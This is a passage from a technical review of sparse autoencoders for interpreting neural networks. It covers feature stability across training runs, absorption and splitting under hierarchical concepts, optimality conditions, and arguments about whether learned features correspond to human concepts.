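| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings, 32,768 atoms | Share of atoms matched one to one | 54% |
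| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 atoms | Average chance that a feature reappears in another run | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Language-model activations, TopK | Average cosine of paired atoms | 0.80 |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 image model, TopK | Average cosine of paired atoms | 0.54 |

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, because larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features across training runs. But the number of shared features can still grow. In the seed comparison on Gemini embeddings, 470 of 512 atoms matched (92%) in the smallest dictionary, 3,564 of 4,096 (87%) in the next, and 17,856 of 32,768 (54%) in the largest.

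We would expect this if larger dictionaries add rarer factors, which are harder to recover. In the larger SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained, with sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the rarest features tended to be unmatched, but some unmatched features fired more often than features found in every run, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Factors crowded into a low-dimensional subspace might account for some of the rest, since they violate the theory's requirement that small groups of atoms never nearly cancel.

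Rare features also need more data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data from the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction often came close to the reference much earlier.

It is less clear how much using embeddings instead of internal activations matters. At 32,768 atoms, the seed results for Gemini embeddings and Pythia are not very far apart, especially given that Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule. But Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their three predictions on the residual stream, the vector that a language model's layers read from and add to. An embedding summarises a whole text, so its factors may differ from those a model uses to process one token.

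Choosing the sparsity level involves a tradeoff. Allowing more active atoms preserved the broad "a" feature, but it lowered agreement between seeds in the tests on Pythia and GPT-2. It also reduced persistence across sizes for the 4,096-atom Gemini SAE, from 73% to 59%. The recovery principle assumes the correct K, which nobody knows for a real network.

### What stability can and can't tell us

An atom that recurs across seeds, sizes and datasets is unlikely to be an arbitrary choice among equally good dictionaries. This supports the third link in the argument, that sparse learning recovers the network's directions, at least for common features. But an objective can also have a unique best answer that is wrong. In the earlier example of two factors that always equal +1 or −1, the L1 penalty is lowest when the atoms lie along the diagonals, so every successful run would find the same wrong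 axes.

Agreement between seeds is, by itself, weak evidence that a method has found the underlying factors. Principal component analysis gives the same components every time on the same data, even though it cannot identify those factors with its Gaussian prior. Its components changed when Peng and colleagues changed the texts, so agreement across datasets is a more demanding test.

The most stable type of SAE is not necessarily the most accurate. On GPT-2, with about 60 active atoms per token, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in an L1-trained SAE, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE, but the L1-trained SAE reconstructed activations less well. Song and colleagues compared the two types on synthetic data with 16 known factors in 8 dimensions, and TopK recovered the true atoms more accurately, with an average cosine of 0.97 compared with 0.63 for the L1-trained SAE.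 However, TopK had an advantage because they gave it the correct number of active factors.

Stability is measured by cosines between atoms, which involve no human judgement, so a stable feature need not be a concept. Stable features do tend to be easier to describe. In the GPT-2 experiment, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had descriptions with perfect detection scores. But a feature can be easy to describe without being stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across seeds, yet their descriptions could still achieve high detection scores.

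## What happens when concepts depend on one another?

The prior behind the L1 penalty treats factors as independent, but one human concept often implies another. Every labrador is a dog, and every word that starts with "sh" starts with "s". The sparsity penalty then favours a dictionary in which the broader concept has a feature with exceptions, or no feature at all.

### The cost of a hierarchy

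Suppose dogs appear in 10% of inputs and labradors in 2%, and a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular directions of length one. The activation for a labrador is the sum of both directions, while the activation for any other dog is the "dog" direction alone. We can compare two dictionaries:

- **Separate atoms for "dog" and "labrador".** Other dogs need one coefficient of 1, and labradors need two. The average L1 norm is 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.120.
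- **A "dog" atom and a combined atom halfway between the two directions.** Other dogs still need one coefficient of 1, but labradors need only the combined atom, with a coefficient of √2 ≈ 1.41. The average is 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 1.41 = 0.108.

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so training favors the second because its L1 penalty is lower. In the second dictionary, the "dog" feature doesn't fire on labradors, an effect called feature absorption. An L0 penalty also favors the second dictionary, because it has an average of 0.10 active atoms, compared with 0.12 for the first.

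Training can reach this solution gradually. If the "labrador" atom moves halfway towards the combined one, the coefficients for a labrador add up to 1.62, compared with 2 for separate atoms and 1.41 for full absorption. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so the dictionary with separate atoms isn't even a local minimum.

This saving depends on the hierarchy. If labradors could appear without dogs, the second dictionary would have to subtract the "dog" atom from the combined one, which an SAE can't do because its coefficients can't be negative.

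In Bayesian terms, absorption makes the features fit the prior better. A factorial prior with the right frequencies predicts "dog" and "labrador" together in 0.2% of inputs, but they actually occur together in 2%. Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0.069 bits for "dog" and "labrador", but 0.002 bits for "other dog" and "labrador". The absorbed features are therefore much closer to independent, although "dog" is a more useful concept than "other dog".

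With more atoms, the broad feature can disappear completely. Suppose every dog belongs to one of five equally common breeds, each with its own direction. The average penalty is 0.20 with a "dog" atom and five breed atoms, but 0.141 with five atoms that each combine "dog" with one breed. The combined atoms make a separate "dog" atom unnecessary, so the penalty produces feature splitting.

The narrow features can also be the ones that disappear if several are active at once. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider k active concepts from one family, such as apple, banana and pear, under an L0 penalty of λ per active atom. Using a single "fruit" atom reduces the penalty by λ(k − 1) but leaves out what distinguishes each fruit, which adds an error of α² per concept. The shared atom therefore gives a lower total loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). In synthetic tests, this formula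 predicted the value of λ at which the switch occurred to within 15% in all 30 settings.

### First-letter features

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption and demonstrated it in language models in *A is for Absorption*. They began with four perpendicular synthetic factors, one active in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. An SAE recovered all four when they were independent. When one of the rarer factors occurred only together with the common one, the rarer factor's atom became the sum of the two, and the feature for the common factor stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present.

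They then looked for features that track the first letter of a word, because the correct letter is known for every token. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn a direction from labelled activations.

One feature seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means that a feature fires on every correct case and on nothing else. It did not fire on the word "short", but a feature for that word did. The atom for "short" had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. However, the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly as the main one, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

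The model relied on the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature to name the first letter. Setting this feature to zero affected the model's ability to do so far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's atom before setting the feature to zero.

They measured absorption as the share of tokens, among those the probe classified correctly, where the letter's own features did not fire and one other feature carried the letter information. This rate rose with larger dictionaries and with fewer active atoms. They found some absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1-trained and TopK SAEs on other models. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where the main feature fires weakly or several other features carry the letter information together.

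Weak firing can occur even without a strict hierarchy. In another synthetic test, the narrower factor occurred without the broader one 5% of the time. The broader factor's feature had a value of 1.00 when that factor occurred alone but 0.67 when both occurred, although the broader factor's true strength was the same.

Splitting doesn't necessarily make features harder to understand. One SAE had separate features for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", both easy to name, which together cover the letter. Absorption is harder to notice. The absorbed "dog" feature in our example fires only on dogs but misses one in five, so someone reading the texts on which it fires would still label it "dogs".

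The sparsity penalty may not be the only cause. Tang and colleagues give an example in which one feature responds only to Border Collies and another to the three remaining breeds. They prove that hierarchies can trap training in such solutions, much as in their earlier two-neuron example.

### Too few active atoms

A hierarchy is an extreme form of dependence, but milder correlations can also distort an SAE's features when the number of active atoms has a fixed limit. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with five perpendicular factors, of which two were active on average. An SAE with an average of two active atoms recovered all five. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but was limited to an average of 1.8 active atoms, and training moved it away from that dictionary.

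The errors had the same sign as the correlations. When the first factor was positively correlated with the other four, the atoms for those four each gained a small positive component of the first factor. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component, and when it was zero, they gained none. Negative mixing could be very common in language, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an atom for French poetry might contain a small negative component of Harry Potter.

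An example from the proof shows why mixing lowers the loss. Suppose factor A occurs alone in 40% of inputs, A and B occur together in another 40%, and only one atom can be active for each input.

1. With pure atoms, the SAE loses B whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4.
2. If the atom for A becomes a 0.6 to 0.4 mixture of A and B, the error falls to 0.154.
3. With one atom for A and another for an equal mixture of A and B, the error would be zero. Since B never occurs alone here, this is full absorption.

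More generally, if some inputs have more active factors than the limit allows, the correct dictionary is provably not a local minimum. The proof assumes an SAE without offsets, in which mixing is always positive, so it doesn't explain the negative components. Offsets probably explain them. An offset can supply the average amount of an omitted factor, so the atoms only have to correct for differences from that average. Those corrections are negative when two factors tend to exclude each other.

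Comparing dictionaries by reconstruction error at equal sparsity can therefore favor an incorrect one over the correct one. In a larger test with 50 factors, 11 were active on average, but the SAE could use only five atoms. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. A limit of 18 atoms also caused mixing, but many atoms remained correct.

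Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right number of active atoms in language models using a proxy, the average absolute cosine between atoms, which rises when many atoms contain a component of the same factor. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active atoms per token. Classifiers built from a few features also worked best at around 200. Most public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed use fewer than 100. But the proxy has a broad minimum on one Gemma layer, so it is better for ruling out numbers that are too low than for finding the best one. The best number may also depend on the concept, since the first-letter features in Gemma Scope were cleanest with roughly 25 to 100 active atoms.

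### Which features can coexist?

These examples start from particular factors. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) instead derives conditions that the features must satisfy at any optimum of the L1 loss, regardless of how the data were generated. It assumes an encoder that always finds the best code.

The condition for two features A and B uses B's coefficient on each input where A is off, divided by B's average coefficient over all inputs. It requires 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two features' atoms, to lie between the smallest and largest of these ratios. The value of 1 − cos θ is 0 when the atoms point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

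With more features, each input on which A is off becomes a point with one coordinate per feature. The 1 − cos θ values together must then form a point inside the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

If the atoms are perpendicular, the pairwise condition gives different answers for different kinds of concepts:

- **Independent features pass.** If B is active in 1% of inputs, always at the same strength, its coefficient ranges from 0 to 100 times its average whether or not A is on. That range contains 1, and also every value for other angles.
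- **Mutually exclusive features pass.** "Poodle" still varies over its whole range when "labrador" is off.
- **Strict hierarchies fail.** When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always 0, so 1 − cos θ would have to be 0. Only identical directions satisfy this.

The condition tests whether we can lower the loss by subtracting a little of B's coefficient from A's and adjusting B's atom to compensate. If B sometimes fires without A, the subtraction would make A's coefficient negative on those inputs. Avoiding that means raising A's coefficient on every input, which adds to the L1 penalty. If B never fires without A, this problem doesn't arise, and the subtraction leads to absorption. The resulting dictionary satisfies the condition because "labrador" and "other dog" are mutually exclusive.

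Ordinary correlation between concepts does not violate the condition. "Paris" and "France" can both be features even if most texts about Paris mention France, as long as some texts focus strongly on Paris without mentioning France. But mutually exclusive categories can violate the condition if every input belongs to exactly one of them. If the atoms are perpendicular, such categories meet the condition only if some inputs belong to none of them.

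This partly explains why SAE features are interpretable. The objective favours mutually exclusive categories, and many of these, such as dog breeds, languages or individual words, are easy to name. But people also use broad concepts that include narrower ones, and an optimal dictionary cannot have separate "dog" and "labrador" features that fire together. A missing "dog" feature is therefore no evidence that the network lacks the concept. Some newer SAE designs are meant to represent hierarchies explicitly.

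Leaving "labrador" out of the dictionary also distorts the "dog" feature. Dorrell derives a similar condition for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and this condition forces part of the "labrador" direction into the "dog" atom. In our example, with only one atom and no penalty or offset, the best atom points about 13 degrees away from "dog" towards "labrador".

### Opposite pairs and endless splitting

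Sparse priors are also a poor fit for variables that are rarely zero. Dorrell discusses a finding by Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues (2025) that SAEs on Gemma 2 learn some features that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These features came in pairs with opposite directions, and the pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative coefficients.

Suppose a network represents the formality of a text along one direction, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the SAE's offset corresponds to 0, a single "formal" atom has an average coefficient of 5. If the offset corresponds to 5, the SAE needs two opposite atoms, "more formal than usual" and "less formal than usual", but the average coefficient falls to 2.5. The median is the best offset because it minimises the average distance to the data.

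Dorrell proves that a single variable never needs more than two atoms. When the penalty is small, one atom is enough if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, because the minimum is then also the median. This fits the observation that the paired features fire on at most half of tokens. By the same logic, if a yes-or-no property is present in 60% of inputs, the best single feature fires on the 40% that lack it.

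With many variables and unlimited atoms, splitting continues much further. If an input activates two atoms with different directions, a single atom pointing from the offset to that input would reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty. The L1 loss is therefore lowest when every input activates at most one atom, and inputs share an atom only if they lie on the same ray from the offset. Inputs close to the offset activate no atom. When the penalty is small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

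The dog example has already reached this limit. Most inputs contain no dog, so the best offset is zero. The inputs that do contain a dog lie on two rays, one for labradors and one for other dogs. No larger dictionary could reconstruct the inputs perfectly with an average L1 norm below 0.108. In real text, dogs appear with many other things, so there would be far more rays, and an atom might represent a whole situation instead of a concept that recurs across situations.

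SAEs have far fewer atoms than training inputs, so they are pushed towards this limit but don't reach it. A stronger penalty also weakens the pressure to split. Dorrell shows that no new atom can help once every reconstruction error is small enough relative to λ. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a toy task with a limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the network's hidden layer, the number of features levelled off when the L1 penalty was moderate but kept growing when it was weak. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty for splitting to reduce, which may be why Peng and colleagues saw some broad features return in very large dictionaries.

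### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a 24,576-atom L1-trained SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 features fired on more than 0.5% of tokens in a sample from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to train the SAE. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features violated the condition, nor did any of the larger sets Dorrell tried, which had up to 100 features.

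Violations did appear when the same SAE processed less familiar data, namely French and German Wikipedia and computer code. English Wikipedia produced none. In English text, one feature fired on foreign words such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fired so widely that a feature for "as" and "like" never fired without it, although the two almost never fired together in the training data. Applying the SAE to other layers produced violations in 22 pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, but none at layers 7 and 9.

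The violations on unfamiliar data show that features can fail the test, so finding none on training data is some evidence that real SAEs behave like Dorrell's ideal ones. The evidence isn't strong, because a pair can pass if the narrower feature fires without the broader one on a single token. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and absorbed features satisfy it, so passing the test doesn't show that the features match the network's factors.

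The failures also suggest that a feature's label may hold only for the kind of text the label was based on. One of the features that failed on Python code fired inside nested indentation there, but on islands and beaches in web text.

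## Why might the recovered factors be concepts that people have?

The prior, the likelihood and the uniqueness theorems don't refer to people, so an argument that the recovered factors are human concepts needs another premise, such as that people and networks share a world, that short descriptions are efficient, that the training text comes from people, or that human attention is limited.

### A shared world

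Some events occur together too often for chance to explain. Barlow's criterion for such "suspicious coincidences" compares how often two events occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

If 10% of texts are French and 10% are legal, we would expect 1% to be both if the two were independent. If 5% are both, the ratio of observed to expected is 5, which suggests that the two have a common cause or belong to some larger unit.

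People seem to be sensitive to Barlow's ratio. *Probabilistic principles in unsupervised learning of visual structure* describes an experiment in which people saw shapes made of several fragments. The experimenters controlled how well the fragments predicted one another. Before and after people saw these shapes, the experimenters timed how quickly they could verify that a shape contained a given part. When that part combined several fragments, people sped up much more for shapes containing two fragments that perfectly predicted each other. The size of this effect depended on the ratio.

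Barlow argued that animals need separate representations of recurring things because learning depends on counting. To learn whether a berry causes illness, an animal has to count how often it has eaten that berry. This is easy if some neuron fires for the berry and for little else. In a dense code, every neuron that responds to the berry also responds to many other things, which makes the count unreliable. A rarely active neuron is also more informative when it fires. If it is active 1% of the time, its firing carries about 6.6 bits, enough to substantially influence a decision.

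A network that predicts text also benefits from learning what goes together, so it might arrive at the same units as people. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this idea. It holds that small summaries capture most of what is relevant for predicting distant parts of the world, and that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same summaries. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict how the rest of the gearbox moves.

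In the discussion of his post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes natural abstractions as information that is relevant to many different things in many different places. Such information is likely to matter to a mind whatever its goals are. He also thinks they are approximately discrete, so two people's intuitive notions of snow can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples even though it has an enormous number of conceivable meanings. But the fourth link, that the summaries are the concepts people use, is itself one of the hypothesis's claims, and Wentworth treats it as something to test.

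*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that if different minds converge on the same concepts, it is mostly because the minds themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera has no use for the concept "blue", even if it explores the same world as a system with a colour camera. Different goals could also lead to different concepts. Imagine two players who see the same 6 by 6 grid and have the same ability to turn each square black or white. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the inner 4 by 4 square black and the rim white. If both need short programs, the first will probably learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "inner square" and "rim".

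Wentworth replies that this matters less for minds with general abilities. People cannot see radio waves, but they found the concept useful once their science was advanced enough. Narrower minds would use only some of the natural abstractions, and those with similar senses and goals would use more of the same ones.

Even people do not always share concepts. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but it is sometimes imaginary. Another commenter expects convergence on "trees" more than on "justice", because our idea of justice probably depends on social instincts with a complicated evolutionary history. Barlow came to think that the best way to code information depends enormously on how the information is used.

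A language model has no senses of its own and is trained to predict tokens. Its training text describes the world people live in, which gives us some reason to expect features for rivers and trees, but much less reason to expect most features to be familiar concepts. Text also contains words that appear together more often than chance would predict but have little to do with the outside world, such as the standard wording of cookie notices.

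### Short descriptions

Peng and colleagues compare atoms to words and ask which words we would choose if we had a limited vocabulary and had to describe every situation briefly. If you see enough different situations, "tree" and "sidewalk" are a better vocabulary than a single word for both, even if the two often occur together. The word "sidewalktree" would save you a word whenever you see a tree beside a sidewalk, but you would need something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree" to describe a tree standing alone, which takes two words instead of one.

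The theorems on atomic features make this intuition precise, and Peng and colleagues suggest that it may also apply to human languages. Linguists have compiled Swadesh lists of concepts that have a word in essentially every language, such as "river", "red", "knee" and "to drink". Different societies may have converged on these words because they efficiently describe a wide range of situations.

That overlap between languages could also arise because the people who made them had similar bodies and needs, such as knees and the need to drink. In addition, the theorems compare one dictionary for a network's representations with another, not with human vocabulary. To conclude that atoms are human concepts, we would have to assume that our words are an efficient sparse code for the same situations. This is doubtful, because people keep both "dog" and "labrador", a combination that a sparsity penalty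 discourages.

Peng and colleagues also provide more direct evidence, using three hierarchies of human categories: letter prefixes, places and species. For each category, they found the feature that best matched the human labels on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. At every level of the three hierarchies, the average match was best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. The largest Gemini SAE also contained chains of features such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. Large dictionaries therefore contain many human categories, but we cannot learn what share of the features are human concepts from a search that starts with human categories.

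Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, develop the idea of economy in a more general form. Suppose we want to send a network's activations to a friend. We can send the dictionary once, and then a code for each activation. The minimum description length principle says to prefer the dictionary that makes the total message shortest, for a given reconstruction error. If each code has L0 non-zero coefficients, the dictionary has D atoms and each coefficient takes B bits, the length of a code is at most about

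L0 × (B + log₂ D)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the atom a coefficient belongs to. By the formula, a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 atoms, 65 active per token, and 7 bits per coefficient needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 neurons at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

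A dictionary can also be too sparse. With one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens, each code would need only one coefficient, but specifying the atom would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the two bracketed terms in their formula instead of adding them.) A dictionary that memorised only 8 billion training activations would need just 33 bits to specify an atom, but the receiver would also need the dictionary, which contains a full copy of every activation. If we count the dictionary as part of the message, description length therefore rules out this trivial solution, which the SAE loss cannot exclude.

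It also tells us when a combined atom is worthwhile. Suppose again that 10% of texts are French and 10% are legal. We can use two atoms, or three mutually exclusive ones for "French only", "legal only" and "French and legal". The table shows the average number of bits needed to say which atoms are active, if we encode each atom separately:

| Share of texts that are both | Two atoms | Three atoms |
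|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% (suspicious coincidence) | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The combined atom shortens the message only in the second case, whereas an L0 penalty favours it in both.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their principle on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different numbers of atoms and levels of sparsity, all to the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits copied from the data, while the narrowest and densest learned small fragments or diffuse patterns like those from PCA. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

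Strokes are easier to understand than diffuse patterns. But if we showed people one of these images and asked what it was, most would say "a seven", and the shortest code has no feature for a seven. Ayonrinde and colleagues also judged the features by looking at them, so the experiment illustrates interpretability more than it measures it.

The shortest code may use units that nobody has named. For example, the tokens that language models process are often built by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of characters, and many of the resulting tokens are word fragments with no meaning of their own.

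In a hierarchy, a human concept can have only a small advantage. In the earlier example, dogs appear in 10% of inputs and labradors in 2%. Encoding "dog" and "labrador" separately takes 0.610 bits per input, while encoding "other dog" and "labrador", the features that absorption produces, takes 0.544. Encoding whether there is a dog and then, only if there is, whether it is a labrador takes 0.541 bits. This keeps the broad concept, but it requires a dictionary with a tree structure and saves less than 1% compared with the features that absorption produces.

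In addition to brevity, Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. For example, we can understand "big", "blue" and "ball" separately and combine them into "big blue ball". They say that any linear decoder meets this requirement, but a linear decoder ensures only that the atoms add up, not that their descriptions do. The absorbed "dog" feature has a linear decoder, yet we can't understand when it fires without knowing about the "labrador" feature.

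### Learning from human text

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they chose their words using their own concepts. If a model has to work out what caused a text in order to predict it, those concepts are among the causes it should find. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly argues that a system that has to predict English captions for pictures needs to understand the pictures in terms of English concepts.

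Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of argument into a theory with two main steps in *From superposition to sparse codes*. First, a network trained to predict classes represents the true factors up to a linear transformation. Second, sparse coding undoes that transformation and finds the individual factors.

The first step relies on a theorem from *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024). The version below is simplified and assumes equally common classes.

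1. Each class c has a direction v_c of length one. The factors z of an example from that class lie on a sphere, with probability proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). They therefore cluster around v_c, and κ sets how tightly.
2. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of class 1 against class 2 are κ(v₁ − v₂) · z, which is linear in the factors.
3. The network turns the input x into a representation f(x) and gives each class the score w_c · f(x). Its predicted log odds are (w₁ − w₂) · f(x).
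4. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the predicted odds equal the true odds for every pair of classes. With enough classes in different directions, this forces f(x) to be a linear function of z.

Next-token prediction uses the same loss, with tokens as the classes. However, language models are unlikely to meet the theorem's assumptions:

- **The factors cluster evenly around one direction per class.** The situations that precede the word "the" are so varied that a single round cluster seems a poor description of them.
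- **Different factors always produce different data.** Two writers with different intentions can write the same sentence.
- **Training reaches the global minimum.** Real training only approximates this.
- **There are as many dimensions as factors.** This rules out the kind of superposition that makes overcomplete dictionaries necessary.
- **The factors are spread continuously over a sphere.** They are then almost never exactly zero, whereas sparse coding works best when most of them are.

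Klindt and colleagues acknowledge the last two problems, which are particularly serious because their argument combines a theorem about dense factors without superposition with a sparse coding step that needs sparse factors in superposition. They hope future theory will close this gap.

The conclusion may still be roughly right even if the proof doesn't apply. When Klindt and colleagues added an image model's representations of a dog and a cat, the sum resembled its representation of a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the resemblance was significantly above a baseline in the model's representations but not in the pixels. But addition alone can't distinguish "a blue triangle and a red square" from "a blue square and a red triangle", which have the same parts, so the model needs another way to record which colour belongs to which shape.

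Klindt and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the true factors are interpretable and that mixtures of them are less so. The theorem does not depend on human labels either. Reizinger and colleagues found that networks could recover factors linearly even when the class labels were not meaningful. The proof does not use the fact that people wrote the text, but that fact is a separate reason to think that the factors behind the text include human concepts.

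Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, adapt this approach to language models. Their factors are discrete concepts that generate both the context and the next token, and may depend on one another in any way. They show that the model's final representation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A × (log probability of each combination of concepts, given x) + b

Here A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If two contexts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, such as whether the text is in French, their representations differ along a direction that corresponds to that concept.

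This version is closer to real language models because it allows different concepts to produce the same text. But the approximation holds only if the context and next token together almost completely determine the concepts. It also requires a set of tokens, one more than the number of dimensions in the layer, that each barely change the probabilities of the concepts when we learn that they came next. This may be plausible for words like "a" and "the", but not for more informative ones like "Constantinople".

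The result also does not imply that sparse coding will find the concepts. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have 134 million combinations, far more than the number of dimensions, so the matrix A can't preserve the probabilities of all of them. In addition, a log probability is zero only when the model is certain, so codes made of log probabilities need not be sparse. They might still be sparse if most contexts leave most concepts at their usual probabilities, since an SAE's offset could account for those, but the theorem does not establish this. The theorem also covers only the last layer, while researchers often train SAEs on earlier ones.

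Liu and colleagues tested four types of SAE on the last layer of three Pythia models. For each of 27 yes-or-no concepts, they trained a classifier on examples that differed only in that concept, then found the SAE feature that best matched the classifier's probabilities. The average correlation was below 0.8 for every type of SAE, so single features captured the concepts only partly. Even these correlations are probably inflated, because each feature was picked as the best of many on a small set of examples.

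### What people can inspect

The simplest argument is that a sparse code gives the reader less to examine. To explain one token using the GPT-2 SAE described above, we need to look at only about 65 active features and can ignore the other 25,000 or so, whereas in a dense code all 768 neurons contribute. Ayonrinde and colleagues add that if features only made sense in combination, we would have to study their interactions. There are about 312 million pairs among 25,000 features, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

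This explains why sparse codes are easier to inspect, but not why their parts have meanings. If we randomly divided a set of texts into 1,000 groups and gave each group its own feature, the code would be as sparse as possible, but the texts on which a feature fires would have nothing in common. Some features from the earlier control with shuffled weights were like this.

Real factors can also be hard to interpret, sometimes because we are looking at the wrong evidence. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that we can understand a feature either as a result of the model's inputs or as a cause of its outputs. For example, a feature could fire in computer code, poetry and legal documents, and always make a closing bracket more likely. The texts might seem unrelated to a reader, but the feature's effect on the output would be easy to describe.

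Other features might make sense only together. In the last layer, a feature adds an amount proportional to its strength to the score of each possible next token. Let a be the feature's strength, and let l₁ and l₂ be its effects on the scores of two tokens when its strength is 1. If everything else stays the same, then

P(token 1) / P(token 2) = constant × exp(a(l₁ − l₂))

As a feature gets stronger, the ratio between the probabilities of two words can only rise or only fall. Suppose the model has inferred the day's temperature and has to complete the sentence "The weather was…". As the temperature goes from −20 to 40 degrees, "mild" first becomes more likely relative to "extreme" and then less likely. One feature whose strength increases with temperature can't produce this pattern, but two features with opposite effects can. Temperature is an ordinary human concept, yet each of the two features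 might look like an arbitrary piece of a curve. An SAE could recover both features exactly and we might still struggle to name either.

Whether a feature has a single meaning can also depend on what the reader has in mind. Klindt and colleagues give the example of "apple", "orange" and "android", where the odd one out is "android" if we are thinking of fruit and "orange" if we are thinking of operating systems.

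### Probability and people

The description-length argument is Bayesian. With the best possible code, an event of probability P takes −log₂ P bits to send, so the shortest description of the data is also the most probable one. Counting the bits in the dictionary amounts to putting a prior on dictionaries, which ordinary SAE training lacks. Barlow's ratio fits the same framework: if texts are both French and legal five times as often as chance predicts, a code that accounts for this saves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on each such text. The theorems about prediction also use Bayes' rule, but without a sparse prior. The readability argument is not Bayesian, because it concerns human memory and attention rather than how the data arise.

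This probability theory doesn't involve human concepts, so each argument needs a further premise about people. The argument from a shared world requires that human senses and goals pick out the same regularities as the network's training. The argument from short descriptions requires that our vocabulary is efficient in the same sense as the dictionary. The argument from human text requires that writers' concepts are among the main causes of what they write, which seems the most plausible of these premises. If this last argument explains most of the interpretability of SAE features, we should expect features to be harder to name in networks trained on data that people did not produce, such as protein sequences.

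## Do people find sparse representations easier to interpret?

In experiments on word vectors and on judgments of how similar objects are, people can usually interpret sparse dimensions better than dense ones. But the sparse versions often differ in other ways too, such as having more dimensions or no negative values, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from sparsity.

### The word-intrusion test

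Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced the standard test. They designed it for topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. A judge sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth is an intruder the judge must find. Most people who see "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow" pick "apple", because the others are all animals. With "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", they can only guess.

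The intruder is a word with a low probability in the topic being tested but a high probability in another topic, so judges can't spot it just because it is rare. The score is the share of judges who find the intruder. For word vectors, researchers usually mix one intruder with the four words that have the highest values on one dimension, so random guessing scores 20% on average.

The test uses only the highest-scoring items in each dimension, so a dimension with several meanings could pass it, just as a polysemantic neuron can seem to have only one meaning.

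### Sparse word vectors

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell applied the test to word vectors in 2012. Their method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), factorises a table of how often words occur together and requires the resulting values to be both sparse and non-negative, so the test can't show which constraint helps.

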